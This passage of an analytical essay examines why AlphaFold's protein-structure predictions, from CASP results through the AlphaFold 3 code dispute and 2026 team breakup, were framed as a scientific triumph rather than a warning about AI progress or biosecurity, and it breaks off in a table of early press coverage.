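# Why AlphaFold was received as a scientific triumph and not as a warning about AI

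## What AlphaFold does and what happened between 2018 and 2026

AlphaFold is a line of artificial intelligence systems that predict the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google owns, entered the first version in a 2018 contest among protein researchers. Two years later, AlphaFold 2's predictions came so close to laboratory measurements that the contest's organisers declared the fifty-year-old problem of predicting protein shapes largely solved. DeepMind then put predicted shapes for nearly every catalogued protein into a free public database, and two of AlphaFold's makers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Most people who wrote about these events focused on medicine and scientific discovery. Few saw a warning that AI was advancing faster than experts expected or that it might help someone cause biological harm. Whether more of them should have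 done so depends partly on what the system can do and how large an advance it was.

### Proteins and their shapes

Proteins carry out most of the functions of living cells. Insulin is a protein, and so are the antibodies that fight infections. A cell builds each protein as a chain of amino acids, small molecules of twenty common kinds, in an order set by the protein's gene. Biologists write that order, the amino-acid sequence, as a string of letters and call each link in the chain a residue. The chain then folds, usually within seconds, into a compact shape that governs what the protein can do. The coronavirus that causes covid-19 attaches to human cells because a protein on its surface fits proteins on theirs. Many drugs work by fitting into a hollow in a target protein, so a chemist designing one needs to know the hollow's shape.

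Measuring a protein's shape is slow. In X-ray crystallography, one of the main methods, researchers have to get many copies of the protein to form a crystal, fire X-rays at it and work out the positions of the atoms from the scattered rays. Some proteins, especially those that sit in cell membranes, are very hard to crystallise. DeepMind's main technical paper, *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021), puts the effort for a single structure at months to years. Reading a sequence from DNA has meanwhile become routine, so far more sequences are known than shapes. When DeepMind announced its result in *AlphaFold* (2020), the main public databases held about 180 million protein sequences and about 170,000 measured structures.

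Biologists had good reason to think that they could calculate the shape instead. In 1961 Christian Anfinsen showed in a refolding experiment that the sequence encodes the folded structure, at least for most proteins. The obstacle is the number of possible shapes. *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* (Bouatta, Sorger and AlQuraishi, 2021) repeats a classic illustration that goes back to Cyrus Levinthal, in which a chain of 100 residues that tried shapes at random would need about 10⁵² years to fold. Simulating the physics of the chain avoids a random search, but when the simulation starts from an unfolded chain, it has worked only for small proteins of ten to 80 residues.

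### The blind test and its score

By the early 1990s several groups were reporting success with shortcuts. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) says some of that success was probably "postdiction", meaning the predictors already knew the answer. To get an honest measure, John Moult of the University of Maryland and others founded CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, in 1994. It has run every two years since.

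The organisers ask laboratories for proteins whose shapes they have just measured, or are about to measure, and have not yet made public. They send the competing teams only the sequences, so no team can look up the answer. *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2021) reports that in the 2020 round, CASP14, human teams had three weeks to return a predicted shape and automatic servers had 72 hours. Independent assessors then compared the predictions with the measurements, seeing only group numbers so that they could not favour a colleague. In that round 97 research groups from 19 countries sent in more than 67,000 predictions.

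The main score is the Global Distance Test, or GDT, which runs from 0 to 100. A computer program lays the predicted shape over the measured one as closely as it can. It then takes one reference atom in each residue and works out how far the predicted atom lies from the measured one. The unit is the ångström, a ten-millionth of a millimetre; a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide. The program finds the percentage of residues that lie within 1 ångström of their measured positions, then within 2, within 4 and within 8, and the score is the average of the four percentages:

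GDT = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

If a prediction for a protein of 200 residues places 120 of them within 1 ångström of their correct positions, 160 within 2, 184 within 4 and 196 within 8, the percentages are 60, 80, 92 and 98. Their average, 82.5, is the GDT. Since each wider band includes the tighter ones, a residue within 1 ångström counts four times, and one that is 6 ångströms off counts once. A prediction that follows the general course of the chain but places most residues loosely might have percentages of 10, 30, 65 and 95, and would score 50. A score of 92.5 requires something like 80, 93, 98 and 99.

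Lupas and colleagues, who served as assessors in 2020, offer a rough guide to these numbers. A largely random model scores about 20. At around 50 the overall arrangement is right, at around 70 the model is accurate both globally and locally, and above 80 the details are increasingly correct. They put the accuracy of a laboratory structure at 95 and above. Moult has informally used a lower threshold of about 90, because measurements also contain errors. AlphaFold 2's typical score fell between these two thresholds, so whether it matched laboratory accuracy depends on which one is used.

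### The result in 2020

The first AlphaFold won in 2018 with a median GDT of 68.5 over all targets and 58.9 on the hardest ones, which are proteins that resemble no known structure. This was already a large step, since the best median on the hardest targets had been about 40 in 2016. In 2020, AlphaFold 2 reached a median of 92.4 overall and 87.0 on the hardest targets.

AlphaFold 2's nearest rival came from David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington. Baker called his own entry a "very distant second" in MIT Technology Review's *DeepMind’s protein-folding AI has solved a 50-year-old grand challenge of biology* (2020). In the same article, John Jumper, who led the AlphaFold team, said it beat the next best team by 25 points on the hardest proteins, which would leave that team at about 62. In 2018 the lead was around six points. BNN Bloomberg (2020) reported that about two thirds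 of AlphaFold 2's predictions matched the measured shape almost perfectly, compared with roughly a tenth of the other teams' predictions.

AlphaFold also led when error was measured as a distance. Jumper and colleagues report a median backbone error of 0.96 ångströms, against 2.8 for the next best method. Their measure leaves out the worst-placed 5 per cent of residues in each protein, which is why DeepMind's announcement has a larger figure, about 1.6 ångströms.

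Kryshtafovych and colleagues found that by 2020 other groups had overtaken the first AlphaFold, and that automatic servers, some of them open to the public, performed at about its level. The field caught up within two years of the 2018 contest, even though DeepMind did not publish full details of its method until many months after the contest.

Some of the assessors at first suspected cheating. Lupas and colleagues describe an online meeting in August 2020 at which one of them, Nick Grishin, said that the anonymous group 427 was either close to solving the problem or had cheated somehow. Lupas's own laboratory had X-ray data on a membrane protein from a microbe but had failed for almost a decade to turn those data into a structure, so nobody could have leaked the answer. The laboratory readily solved the structure using group 427's prediction as a starting point. That prediction scored around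 80, and the next best around 55. The organisers also found the 2020 targets harder than those of the previous few rounds, so an easy set of proteins does not explain the result.

### How AlphaFold 2 works

AlphaFold 2 is a neural network, a program that learns numerical settings from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Its input is one protein's sequence and those of related proteins, from the same and other organisms, with matching positions lined up in columns.

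The sequences of related proteins give evidence about a protein's shape. A doctoral student who attended the 2020 conference gives a simple example in Oxford Protein Informatics Group's *CASP14*. Two residues are far apart along the chain but touch in the folded protein, where they attract each other because one is negatively charged and the other positively charged. If a mutation makes the negative residue positive, the two repel each other, and the protein may not fold unless the other residue becomes negative. Such residues therefore tend to change together over evolutionary time, so when two columns of the alignment vary together, the corresponding residues are probably in contact.

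Earlier methods, including the first AlphaFold, summarized the alignment as statistics and used these to estimate the distances between residues. A separate procedure then looked for a shape that fitted the distances, which could contradict one another. AlphaFold 2 takes the sequences themselves as input and outputs the positions of the atoms, so training could adjust the whole network at once to make the final shape more accurate.

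The network has two main stages. The first, called the Evoformer, updates two tables of numbers together. One represents the related sequences, and the other represents every pair of residues in the protein. The tables exchange information through 48 successive blocks, largely using "attention", a technique from machine translation in which a network learns which parts of its input should influence which other parts. The pair table also has to be geometrically consistent. If residue A is close to B and B is close to C, then A cannot be far from C, so the designers included operations that update the pairs three residues at a time.

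The second stage turns the tables into a structure. It treats each residue as a separate rigid piece, starts with all the pieces at the same point, and then shifts and rotates them into place. The result goes back through the whole network several times, usually improving on each pass. Jumper and colleagues traced the intermediate shapes and found that the right structure for one protein in the contest appeared within the first few layers, while for a small coronavirus protein the network kept rearranging the pieces almost to the end. They also removed components one by one and found that many mechanisms contributed to the accuracy.

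The network gives every residue in a predicted shape a confidence score, which estimates how well that part of the prediction would agree with a measurement. The team tested the scores on 10,795 protein chains whose structures became public after the cut-off for its training data. The scores had a correlation of 0.76 with true accuracy, good enough for a biologist to tell which parts of a prediction to trust.

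DeepMind trained the system on the roughly 170,000 structures in the Protein Data Bank, the public archive where experimentalists deposit their results, and on the network's own most confident predictions for a set of about 350,000 other sequences. The main training run took about a week and fine-tuning took another four days, on 128 cores of Google's specialised chips. DeepMind compared this computing power to that of 100 to 200 graphics processors and called it "relatively modest" next to what other leading models of the time used. The trained network can predict the structure of a protein of 384 residues in about a minute on one graphics processor.

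Computing power alone is a weak explanation for DeepMind's lead. Kryshtafovych and colleagues thought that the other CASP teams combined probably had far more people and machines, but that these were spread across many competing groups. They credited DeepMind with unmatched expertise in deep learning and with new ideas. DeepMind also relied on decades of public data that other people had paid for and collected.

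### What it left undone, and the dispute over "solved"

AlphaFold predicts a protein's final shape but does not explain how the chain folds into it. Bouatta and colleagues compare AlphaFold 2 to a powerful new experimental technique for finding structures, one that leaves the physics of folding about as poorly understood as before.

The system also works better on some proteins than others. Five of its predictions in CASP14 scored below 70. Three were of proteins that form part of a larger complex, where neighbouring chains help determine the shape, but the contestants had only the single chain. The other two were of proteins whose structures laboratories had measured by nuclear magnetic resonance, a method that suits flexible molecules and may itself be less exact. Jumper and colleagues add that accuracy drops substantially when a protein has fewer than about 30 known relatives. Many proteins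 also change shape as they work, and some have stretches with no settled shape, neither of which a single static picture can show.

Within days of the announcement, the crystallographer John Helliwell raised a further objection in *DeepMind and CASP14*. He distinguished a protein's fold, the general course of its chain, from its detailed structure, the position of each atom, and pointed out that function depends on the detail. He also noted that about a third of all proteins contain a metal, and that predicting which metal binds where remained unsolved. The CASP results partly answer this objection. For a few targets, AlphaFold 2 accurately modelled the surroundings of a bound zinc or haem group, even though the calculation included neither the metal nor the haem.

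AlphaFold 2 does not design proteins either. It takes an existing sequence and predicts the protein's shape, whereas a designer starts from a desired shape or function and looks for a sequence that will produce it. AI systems that propose new proteins or other biological molecules are called biological design tools, and AlphaFold 2 is not one of them. A designer can use a predictor to check whether a proposed sequence is likely to fold as intended. But it is a mistake to judge AlphaFold's danger by what a design tool could do, because the two are different kinds of system.

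Given these gaps, the word "solved" needed qualifying, and CASP's organisers mostly qualified it. Andriy Kryshtafovych, one of the organisers, called the problem "largely solved for single proteins" in CASP's press release, *Artificial intelligence solution to a 50-year-old science challenge could ‘revolutionise’ medical research* (2020). Moult said in Scientific American's *DeepMind’s AI Makes Gigantic Leap in Solving Protein Structures* that "In some sense the problem is solved." Headlines have less room for such qualifications, and those on the CASP press release and DeepMind's announcement both referred to a solution to a 50-year-old challenge.

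Critics objected in principle that a method that depends on related sequences has not solved the protein folding problem, because a real protein folds without them. They also said that a solution should explain how a protein folds. Kryshtafovych and colleagues replied to the first objection that, among the hardest targets in 2020, accuracy did not fall as the number of related sequences shrank, although they acknowledged that DeepMind's larger sample showed some dependence below 30 sequences. To the second, they replied that a protein needs no special pathway because its energy falls steadily as it folds, which is enough to guide it. Scientists have also designed many working proteins without planning a pathway for them. Kryshtafovych and colleagues did concede that people were uneasy about not knowing what the network had learned.

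Lupas and colleagues thought such objections came down to semantics. But they listed much that AlphaFold 2 did not cover, including how proteins recognise their partners and respond to changing conditions, and they called the system the first step on a new path. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a Columbia University biologist who builds prediction systems himself, drew a more useful distinction in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020). In an engineering problem, he wrote, competent people know which pieces are needed, however hard the work may be, whereas in a scientific problem nobody knows how to get from start to finish. He thought AlphaFold 2 had turned most of what remained in structure prediction into engineering, but that the process of folding was still a scientific problem, which might take five years or a hundred to solve.

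The argument was over how much the phrase "protein folding problem" should cover, and hardly anyone disputed the scores. The narrower claim is that a program can usually predict the static shape of a single protein about as well as an experiment can measure it. The blind test and the thousands of later structures on which the team checked its network strongly support this claim, which is enough for explaining AlphaFold's reception.

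### From 2018 to 2026

The main events run as follows.

- 2018: The first AlphaFold wins CASP13.
- November 2020: The organisers of CASP14 announce AlphaFold 2's result.
- July 2021: DeepMind publishes the method and the code, and opens the AlphaFold Database with the European Bioinformatics Institute (EMBL-EBI).
- July 2022: The database expands to nearly all catalogued proteins, more than 200 million.
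- May 2024: AlphaFold 3 extends the predictions to the ways in which proteins combine with DNA, RNA and potential drugs.
- October 2024: Jumper and Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, share half of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry.
- July 2026: News breaks that Google DeepMind has dissolved the AlphaFold team.

The last of these made headlines, including Moon's (2026) *Google shuts down its Nobel-prize winning AlphaFold project*, but the database and the prediction server stayed open. Moult was not surprised. He told Randolph, in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team*, that the company had picked a problem where it could clearly show whether it had succeeded, and then it did succeed. He added that a "whole string" of related problems remained, including how proteins switch between shapes.

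### Frames, warnings and rival explanations

Most people learned of these events through a frame, which is the selection and emphasis that leads an audience to see an event as a particular kind of story. A frame can be fair, but it can also mislead even when every sentence is true. CASP's 2020 press release had a headline about a solution that could "revolutionise" medical research. The same result would have supported a headline about an AI company that far outperformed nearly a hundred research groups on its second attempt. Readers of that headline might have wondered what else such a company could do, whereas the real one would naturally make them wonder which diseases might benefit.

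AlphaFold could be seen as a warning about either of two things. One is AI progress, because AlphaFold suggests that AI may solve hard problems sooner than experts expect. After the 2018 contest, AlQuraishi expected a median GDT between 70 and 90 by 2022, and he did not expect most targets to pass 90 until the late 2020s. They passed it in 2020. It is less clear how far that surprise carries over to other fields. Bouatta and colleagues point out that protein structure prediction shared some convenient features with Go, the board game that DeepMind's programs had mastered earlier: a vast space of possibilities, a clear score to aim at and plenty of data. AlphaFold is weaker evidence about the many problems that lack such a score or that much data.

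Someone worried about misuse could see AlphaFold as evidence that AI may help people cause biological harm. This concern depends on uplift, which is the ability to cause harm that a tool adds to what is already available. If the Protein Data Bank already contains a measured structure of a toxin, a prediction of the same structure gives a would-be poisoner almost no uplift. Any uplift would have to come from proteins that nobody has measured, or from using predictions as one step in a longer process.

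The warning that an AI tool could be misused is separate from the warning that specialists had underestimated AI. AlphaFold might be harmless and still support the second, and a tool that surprised nobody might still be useful to a poisoner.

Several explanations could explain why neither warning became the main story. One is benefit framing, meaning that the company, the contest's organisers and the press presented AlphaFold as good for medicine, and audiences came to see it that way. If so, we would expect even writers who had reason to mention risk to have left it out, and we would expect experiments to show that messages about benefits make people less worried about AI.

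Another possible explanation is AlphaFold's narrow domain. Its makers built it for a single task, unlike a general-purpose model such as the one behind a chatbot. It cannot hold a conversation or act in the world, so people may not have counted it as the kind of AI that threatens anyone. If this explanation is right, we should find that the same newspapers and prize-givers that celebrated AlphaFold sounded alarmed about general-purpose systems in the same years.

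The simplest alternative to an explanation based on framing is that there was little risk to report. If biosecurity specialists judge that structure prediction gives little help to someone trying to cause harm, then reporting that didn't mention misuse was accurate. This explanation is only partial, however, because a system with no potential for misuse can still show how fast AI is advancing.

Finally, biologists use AlphaFold, but few other people do. Chatbots came into offices and schools, so many more people could form opinions about them from experience. Surveys should therefore find that people's views of AI reflect the tools they encounter themselves and seldom concern protein research.

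These explanations are compatible, and much of the evidence fits more than one of them. If a newspaper article never mentions danger, the cause could be benefit framing, or there may have been no danger for an honest reporter to mention. Telling the two apart requires knowing what the experts believed when the article appeared.

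## How DeepMind presented AlphaFold, in its own documents

DeepMind had to decide before anyone else whether AlphaFold carried a risk worth mentioning. It announced each version publicly, and in 2022 it described some of the private discussion behind the first release. Comparing the announcements with that account shows what the company had considered when it chose what to emphasise.

### The announcements of 2020 and 2021

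On 30 November 2020, the day the CASP14 results came out, DeepMind presented AlphaFold 2 as a scientific advance with practical uses. Near the top, its announcement mentioned treatments for disease and enzymes that break down industrial waste, and further down it mentioned drug design, environmental sustainability and the response to future pandemics. The pandemic example was the most concrete, because DeepMind had predicted the shapes of several proteins of the virus that causes covid-19, and laboratory measurements had since confirmed two of them.

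DeepMind quoted four outside scientists, all of whom praised AlphaFold highly. Two of them, John Moult and Andrei Lupas, had helped to run or judge the contest. The others were Arthur Levinson, chief executive of the biotechnology company Calico, and Venki Ramakrishnan, a Nobel laureate and president of the Royal Society. Ramakrishnan said the advance had come "decades before many people in the field would have predicted". He and DeepMind presented this as a reason to be excited about biology, though anyone worried about the pace of AI could have used it as a warning.

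DeepMind included only scientific caveats. It said that some predictions would be imperfect and that much remained to learn about how proteins form complexes or interact with DNA. It wrote nothing about misuse, but outsiders had little to misuse yet, because DeepMind had not released AlphaFold 2's code or its collection of predictions. Researchers who thought the system might help them had to email the company a few lines about their work.

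In July 2021, a week after DeepMind published AlphaFold's code, Hassabis announced a free database of more than 350,000 predicted structures in *Putting the power of AlphaFold into the world's hands*. It covered the roughly 20,000 proteins of the human body and those of 20 other organisms, from the gut bacterium *E. coli* to the mouse. Hassabis connected the database with cures for diseases, antibiotic resistance, microplastic pollution and climate change. The early users he named included the Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative, which seeks treatments for illnesses of the world's poorest people, and a University of Portsmouth centre that engineers enzymes to recycle plastic. The centre's director, John McGeehan, said that AlphaFold had done in a weekend what took his team months and years.

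This announcement didn't mention possible harm either. EMBL-EBI, the public partner, chose much the same emphasis. The summary of its *DeepMind and EMBL release the most complete database of predicted 3D structures* (2021) highlights neglected diseases, antibiotic resistance and plastic recycling.

### What DeepMind had discussed in private

Fourteen months later, five DeepMind employees described a process that neither announcement had mentioned. In *How our principles helped define AlphaFold's release*, Kavukcuoglu, Kohli and colleagues (2022) wrote that it began during preparations for the 2020 contest, when the company realised that AlphaFold 2 might succeed. Staff asked what unintended consequences the system could have and how to share it responsibly. Many of the questions lay outside their expertise, so they consulted more than 30 specialists in biology, biosecurity, bioethics, human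 rights and other fields. An internal committee that meets every two weeks to review DeepMind's projects then endorsed the release plan.

Kavukcuoglu and colleagues write that DeepMind started out cautious about both accidental and deliberate harm, and considered how AlphaFold might interact with existing and future technologies. Its discussions with experts made it clearer that AlphaFold would not make it "meaningfully easier to cause harm with proteins", because there were so many practical barriers. Future advances would still need careful evaluation. Many of the experts also argued strongly that free and widespread access would do the most good. By September 2022, DeepMind knew of no misuse.

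The consultation did change the release. DeepMind had considered leaving out AlphaFold's low-confidence predictions, and the experts persuaded it to publish them with clear labels. They also urged it to give extra help to underfunded fields, which led to partnerships on neglected diseases. DeepMind's handling of biosecurity is harder to judge from outside, because the account leaves out the advisers' names, how many of them worked on biosecurity and whether any of them disagreed with the conclusion.

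*AlphaFold reveals the structure of the protein universe* (Hassabis, 2022), which announced the expansion of the database in July 2022, was the first of the company's announcements to mention this process, in a sentence about the 30 experts. The fuller account followed in September. By then hundreds of thousands of people had visited the database or used the code, so it was too late for a specialist who disagreed with DeepMind's judgement to object before the release.

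DeepMind had spent considerable time on risk but left it out of the two announcements that introduced AlphaFold 2 and the database to the public, which is some evidence for benefit framing. But the omission also fits a simpler explanation, since a company whose advisers have told it that the danger is small may see nothing to report. Few readers would have expected the topic either, if *Our approach to biosecurity for AlphaFold 3* (Griffin, Howard and colleagues, 2024) is right that discussions of AI and biosecurity were "rare" in 2020.

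The published texts are not enough to establish which of these motives was at work, or how the emphasis affected readers. The first question would take drafts, emails or testimony from the writers, and the second would take surveys and experiments. Whatever the motive for the omission, one sentence about the consultation in 2020 or 2021 would have shown reporters that biosecurity was a reasonable thing to ask about, and whom to ask.

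Kavukcuoglu and colleagues describe a review in which DeepMind's staff and advisers discussed whether AlphaFold could help someone cause harm. The account contains no sign that they discussed whether a success so far ahead of forecasts should change anyone's expectations about AI.

### The database as a public act

The AlphaFold Database probably did more for the system's reputation than any announcement, because biologists could use it. DeepMind supplies most of the predictions, and its partner, EMBL-EBI, curates them. EMBL-EBI is a not-for-profit institute that manages more than 40 collections of biological data. The database's "about" page compares uncurated data to a tonne of bricks and curated data to a house. EMBL-EBI organises the predictions and links them to the archives of measured structures and known sequences that biologists already consult.

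Under the licence terms on the AlphaFold Database home page, anyone may use the data for academic or commercial purposes, provided they give credit. Users can also download the entire collection at once, so if DeepMind's advisers had underestimated the danger, the company could have closed the website but could not have recalled the copies.

In the year after its launch, the database grew from 350,000 structures to nearly a million, and in July 2022 it grew to more than 200 million, covering about a million species. EMBL's *Millions of protein complexes added to AlphaFold database* reports that in March 2026 the partners added 1.7 million predictions of complexes in which two copies of the same protein bind together. The chip maker NVIDIA and Seoul National University helped with the calculations, which would take about 17 million hours on a graphics processor to repeat.

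The number of users has also grown. Hassabis reported more than 500,000 in July 2022, EMBL reported over three million in October 2025, and by March 2026 the figure was over 3.4 million, in 190 countries. EMBL counts "people" or "users", while DeepMind's anniversary post of November 2025 described roughly the same total as "over 3 million researchers". The website is open to everyone, so some of these people must be students or merely curious. Even a fraction of three million would be a very large audience for a structural biology tool.

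Outside groups now contribute predictions to the AlphaFold database too, and the people who run it readily describe these additions in terms of their benefits. EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Database welcomes community datasets* lists more than 350,000 predicted structures of viral proteins from one collection and over 85,000 from another, which covers more than 4,400 viruses. Earlier databases had excluded viral proteins or held only a few, according to the University of Glasgow's *Scientists launch world's most comprehensive human virus protein database*. EMBL-EBI presented the new structures as a help with pandemic preparedness, which they may well be, though someone worried about misuse might have wanted to know who had assessed them.

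Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed* mentions reports that Hassabis's decision to make AlphaFold free caused friction inside Google, because the system brought in prestige but little direct revenue. The company was less generous with the next version.

### The dispute over AlphaFold 3

On 8 May 2024 *Nature* published a paper on AlphaFold 3 by DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs, a sister company that uses AlphaFold to look for drugs. Google's announcement, *AlphaFold 3 predicts the structure and interactions of all of life’s molecules*, reported an improvement of at least 50 per cent over existing methods in predicting how proteins interact with other types of molecule. It named malaria vaccines, cancer treatments and hardier crops among the benefits of the AlphaFold line. This time the company discussed risk in the launch announcement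 rather than in a later account. In a section on responsibility, it reported consulting more than 50 experts about the systems' capabilities and risks.

The AlphaFold 3 paper came without the code. Scientists could use the system only through a website, for non-commercial work and at first for no more than ten predictions a day. They also had to pick small molecules, which include many drugs, from a fixed list. A university chemist therefore could not use it to predict how a newly invented drug might bind to its target, while Isomorphic was using it to design drugs with pharmaceutical companies.

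Within a week, ten researchers, including Wankowicz and Beltrao, objected in an open letter to *Nature*, *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*, that nobody outside the company could verify the paper's claims or build on them. One of the ten, Roland Dunbrack of the Fox Chase Cancer Center, had reviewed the paper for *Nature* and had repeatedly asked for the code without getting it. The paper came instead with pseudocode, an outline of the program's steps, which the ten thought would take months to turn into working software. They contrasted this with AlphaFold 2, whose open code other scientists had adapted for protein design and predicting complexes.

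More than 1,000 scientists had signed by the end of May, according to *AlphaFold 3 angst* in Genetic Engineering & Biotechnology News. Mohammed AlQuraishi, whose group had begun rebuilding AlphaFold 3 from the pseudocode, accused *Nature* of a double standard because it expects academics to share their code. Anshul Kundaje of Stanford University wrote that what *Nature* had published was "in fact an advertisement and at best a white paper". *Nature* replied in an editorial that most of the world's research is privately funded and never reaches a peer-reviewed journal, so journals should work with companies that are willing to publish.

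Biosecurity did come up as a possible justification for secrecy. Magdalena Skipper, *Nature*'s editor-in-chief, listed it among the factors that the journal weighs in decisions about code, in a statement to Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024). But *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source*, in the magazine of the American Society for Biochemistry and Molecular Biology, points out that DeepMind itself never explicitly gave that reason. According to *Nature*'s own news report, excerpted in Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*, the company instead said that a website struck the right balance between access for research and its commercial interests. A safety argument would also have been hard to reconcile with DeepMind's own assessment, since John Jumper reportedly told the press that the benefits of AlphaFold 3 far outweighed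 its marginal biosecurity risks.

After more than 500 people had signed the letter, the company quickly promised to release the full model for academic use within six months, and it did so on 11 November 2024. At first, anyone could download the code for non-commercial use, but the company gave the weights only to academic researchers who asked for them. The weights are the numerical settings that the network learned in training, and the code is of little use without them. By June 2026 the code's licence also permitted commercial use, but the instructions for Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold 3* still reserved the weights for applicants whom the company approves at its "sole discretion". Companies can instead use OpenFold3, an open rebuild of the system, which Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions* covered in October 2025.

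More than a thousand scientists signed a letter protesting that too few people could use AlphaFold. The letter doesn't show whether they judged the biological risk to be small or hadn't thought about it. The people who knew the system best were pressing the company for more openness, so a reporter following the dispute would have written a story about scientific publishing.

### From one success to all of science

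Kundaje's remark about advertising was about AlphaFold 3 itself. A broader criticism is that AlphaFold serves as an advertisement for AI in general and lends credibility to products that have little to do with it.

DeepMind made claims about AI in general from the beginning. In the first paragraph of the 2020 announcement, it wrote that the result demonstrated the impact AI can have on scientific discovery. In 2021 Hassabis called the database a great example of the benefits AI can bring to humanity. A year later DeepMind described AlphaFold as the "first big proof point of our founding thesis", that AI can dramatically speed up discovery and so advance humanity. DeepMind made its broadest claim in the anniversary post of November 2025, where it called AlphaFold "the template for how AI can accelerate all of science to digital speed" and named fusion and the Earth sciences among the fields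 to come.

That post supports the claim mostly with evidence about biology. It describes work on honeybee breeding and heart disease, and two Turkish undergraduates who taught themselves structural biology from online tutorials and later published 15 papers. DeepMind also cited an independent analysis by the Innovation Growth Lab, which suggests that researchers who use AlphaFold 2 submit over 40 per cent more novel experimental structures. Such figures are good evidence that AlphaFold is useful, though productive laboratories may also be quicker to adopt new tools. The figures have no bearing on fusion. The post mentions no risks, even though it promotes AlphaProteo, a DeepMind system that designs new proteins and is therefore a biological design tool.

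The argument for the charge is that people use one word, "AI", for very different systems. AlphaFold earned its reputation in a blind test against measured answers, after training on decades of careful public data. A chatbot that gives legal advice or summarises the news has had no such test. People who hear that AI has cracked a fifty-year-old problem in biology may trust the chatbot more than its own record warrants, and the confusion benefits a company that sells both. Derek Lowe, a medicinal chemist, made a related point about AlphaFold's own field when AlphaFold 3 appeared. He warned, in a quote published by Genetic Engineering & Biotechnology News, that better structures do not lead directly to a drug or to a better chance of passing toxicity tests.

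The best reply is that the systems have more in common than their uses suggest. AlphaFold 2 relied on attention, which language models also use. AlphaFold 3 builds structures with a diffusion network that starts from a cloud of atoms and refines it step by step, much as an image generator turns random noise into a picture. The same people can also work on both kinds of system. In 2026 Jumper and another AlphaFold researcher, Jonas Adler, joined a Google team working to improve the company's AI for programming, according to a Financial Times report that the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 relayed in *专注Gemini 谷歌解散AI系统AlphaFold团队* (2026). And DeepMind's announcements discussed AI only as a tool for science, and none cited AlphaFold as a reason to use a chatbot.

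The reply is right about methods, because a technique that works on proteins may well work elsewhere, so AlphaFold was fair evidence of what AI research could achieve. But it doesn't hold for reliability. AlphaFold's predictions were trustworthy because they had been tested, and each new product needs its own testing. DeepMind has also moved away from the template it praised. Pushmeet Kohli, who leads its science research, told the Financial Times that the company had changed its strategy of building each project around one grand challenge. It now concentrates on systems driven by Gemini, its general-purpose model, that assist scientists and may eventually automate parts of their work. A spokesperson told Scientific American in 2026 that many members of the AlphaFold team had moved on more than a year earlier, which was before the anniversary post appeared.

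From the first announcement, DeepMind encouraged readers to generalise from proteins to science as a whole, and it never asked them to treat AlphaFold as a special case. Its own texts therefore give little support to the idea that AlphaFold's narrow domain kept risk out of the discussion. If AlphaFold is evidence about AI in general, it is also evidence of how fast AI is advancing, including in fields where the consequences may be less welcome, but DeepMind drew only the hopeful conclusions.

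## What the press wrote about AlphaFold from 2020 to 2026

Reporters could have departed from DeepMind's emphasis by asking how someone might misuse AlphaFold 2, or what a company that had outperformed an entire field might do next. The best place to look for such questions is the coverage from the days after 30 November 2020, because the result was new and journalists had to explain why it mattered.

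### Grand headlines, sober articles

Brigitte Nerlich, who studies the language of science, reviewed the first headlines in *Protein folding and science communication*, published by Making Science Public. The Times called the result biology's "holy grail" on two consecutive days, and the Daily Star and the i newspaper used the same phrase. In another headline, The Times announced that DeepMind's computer had solved a new puzzle, "life". The Daily Mail ran "Riddle that could cure the incurable". DeepMind had written about solving a problem, but headline writers often called it a mystery or a riddle that scientists had "cracked".

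Nerlich found most of the articles themselves "relatively sober". She took only a quick look and gives no count, so this is an experienced reader's impression and weak evidence of how many were sober. But her examples come from both tabloids and broadsheets. She also points out that sub-editors write the headlines, which helps explain how a careful article could get a grand headline.

She objected to hype and stale metaphors, and the critics she quotes had similar complaints. The science writer Philip Ball said it was "badly and sometimes even dangerously untrue" that the secret of life is a code in the cell that scientists only have to crack, but the danger he had in mind was a false picture of biology. Lior Pachter, a computational biologist, didn't mind Google promoting impressive work, but he objected to colleagues who ought to know better "screaming" that protein folding was solved.

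AlphaFold reminded Nerlich of earlier announcements about the human genome, stem cells and synthetic biology, all of which had proved more complicated than promised. People who remember those episodes will naturally ask whether AlphaFold can deliver. Synthetic biology had also led to public arguments about safety, but neither she nor Ball discussed that part of the comparison.

### Nine reports from the first week

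This section covers nine articles from eight general, business, technology and science publications, which is a small sample of the coverage. The articles and their headlines show what reporters thought worth asking and how editors promoted the story.

Four articles were written for a general audience: the BBC's *One of biology's biggest mysteries 'largely solved' by AI*, a report by Cade Metz for The New York Times (2020), The Economist's *AI may have the answer to one of biology’s biggest challenges* and a Guardian story that the Taipei Times (2020) reprinted. In a fifth, *Inside DeepMind’s four-year mission to solve one of biology’s greatest challenges*, Williams (2020) asked who would benefit. It appeared in the New Statesman, a British political weekly.

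The business magazine Fortune published two articles by its AI editor on the day of the results. *In a major scientific breakthrough, A.I. predicts the exact shape of proteins* (Kahn, 2020) reported the news, and *Know when to fold 'em* (Kahn, 2020) told the longer story of how DeepMind had done it. The last two articles are MIT Technology Review's report and Ewen Callaway's for Nature, which Scientific American reprinted.

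| Report | Main benefits | People quoted or cited | Doubts and worries |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBC | New drugs, research on covid-19 and other illnesses | Two CASP organisers, two other protein scientists | Protein complexes and interactions still to be worked out |
| The New York Times | Understanding disease, new medicines | Three DeepMind staff, two from CASP, a protein designer, a clinical researcher | Affects only a small part of drug development |
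| Taipei Times (from the Guardian) | Medicines, better crops, enzymes that break down plastic | Hassabis and the president of the Royal Society | None |
| The Economist | Cell biology, faster drug development, Alzheimer's disease | Two DeepMind staff, one CASP organiser, two other biologists | Shapes are static, method not yet published |
| Williams (New Statesman) | Healthcare and drug development | Jumper, Hassabis, a company spokesperson, the president of the Royal Society | Google's power, privacy, who will pay |
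| Kahn (Fortune, news) | New medicines, crops, enzymes | Two DeepMind staff, two from CASP, two other biologists | No decision yet on access |
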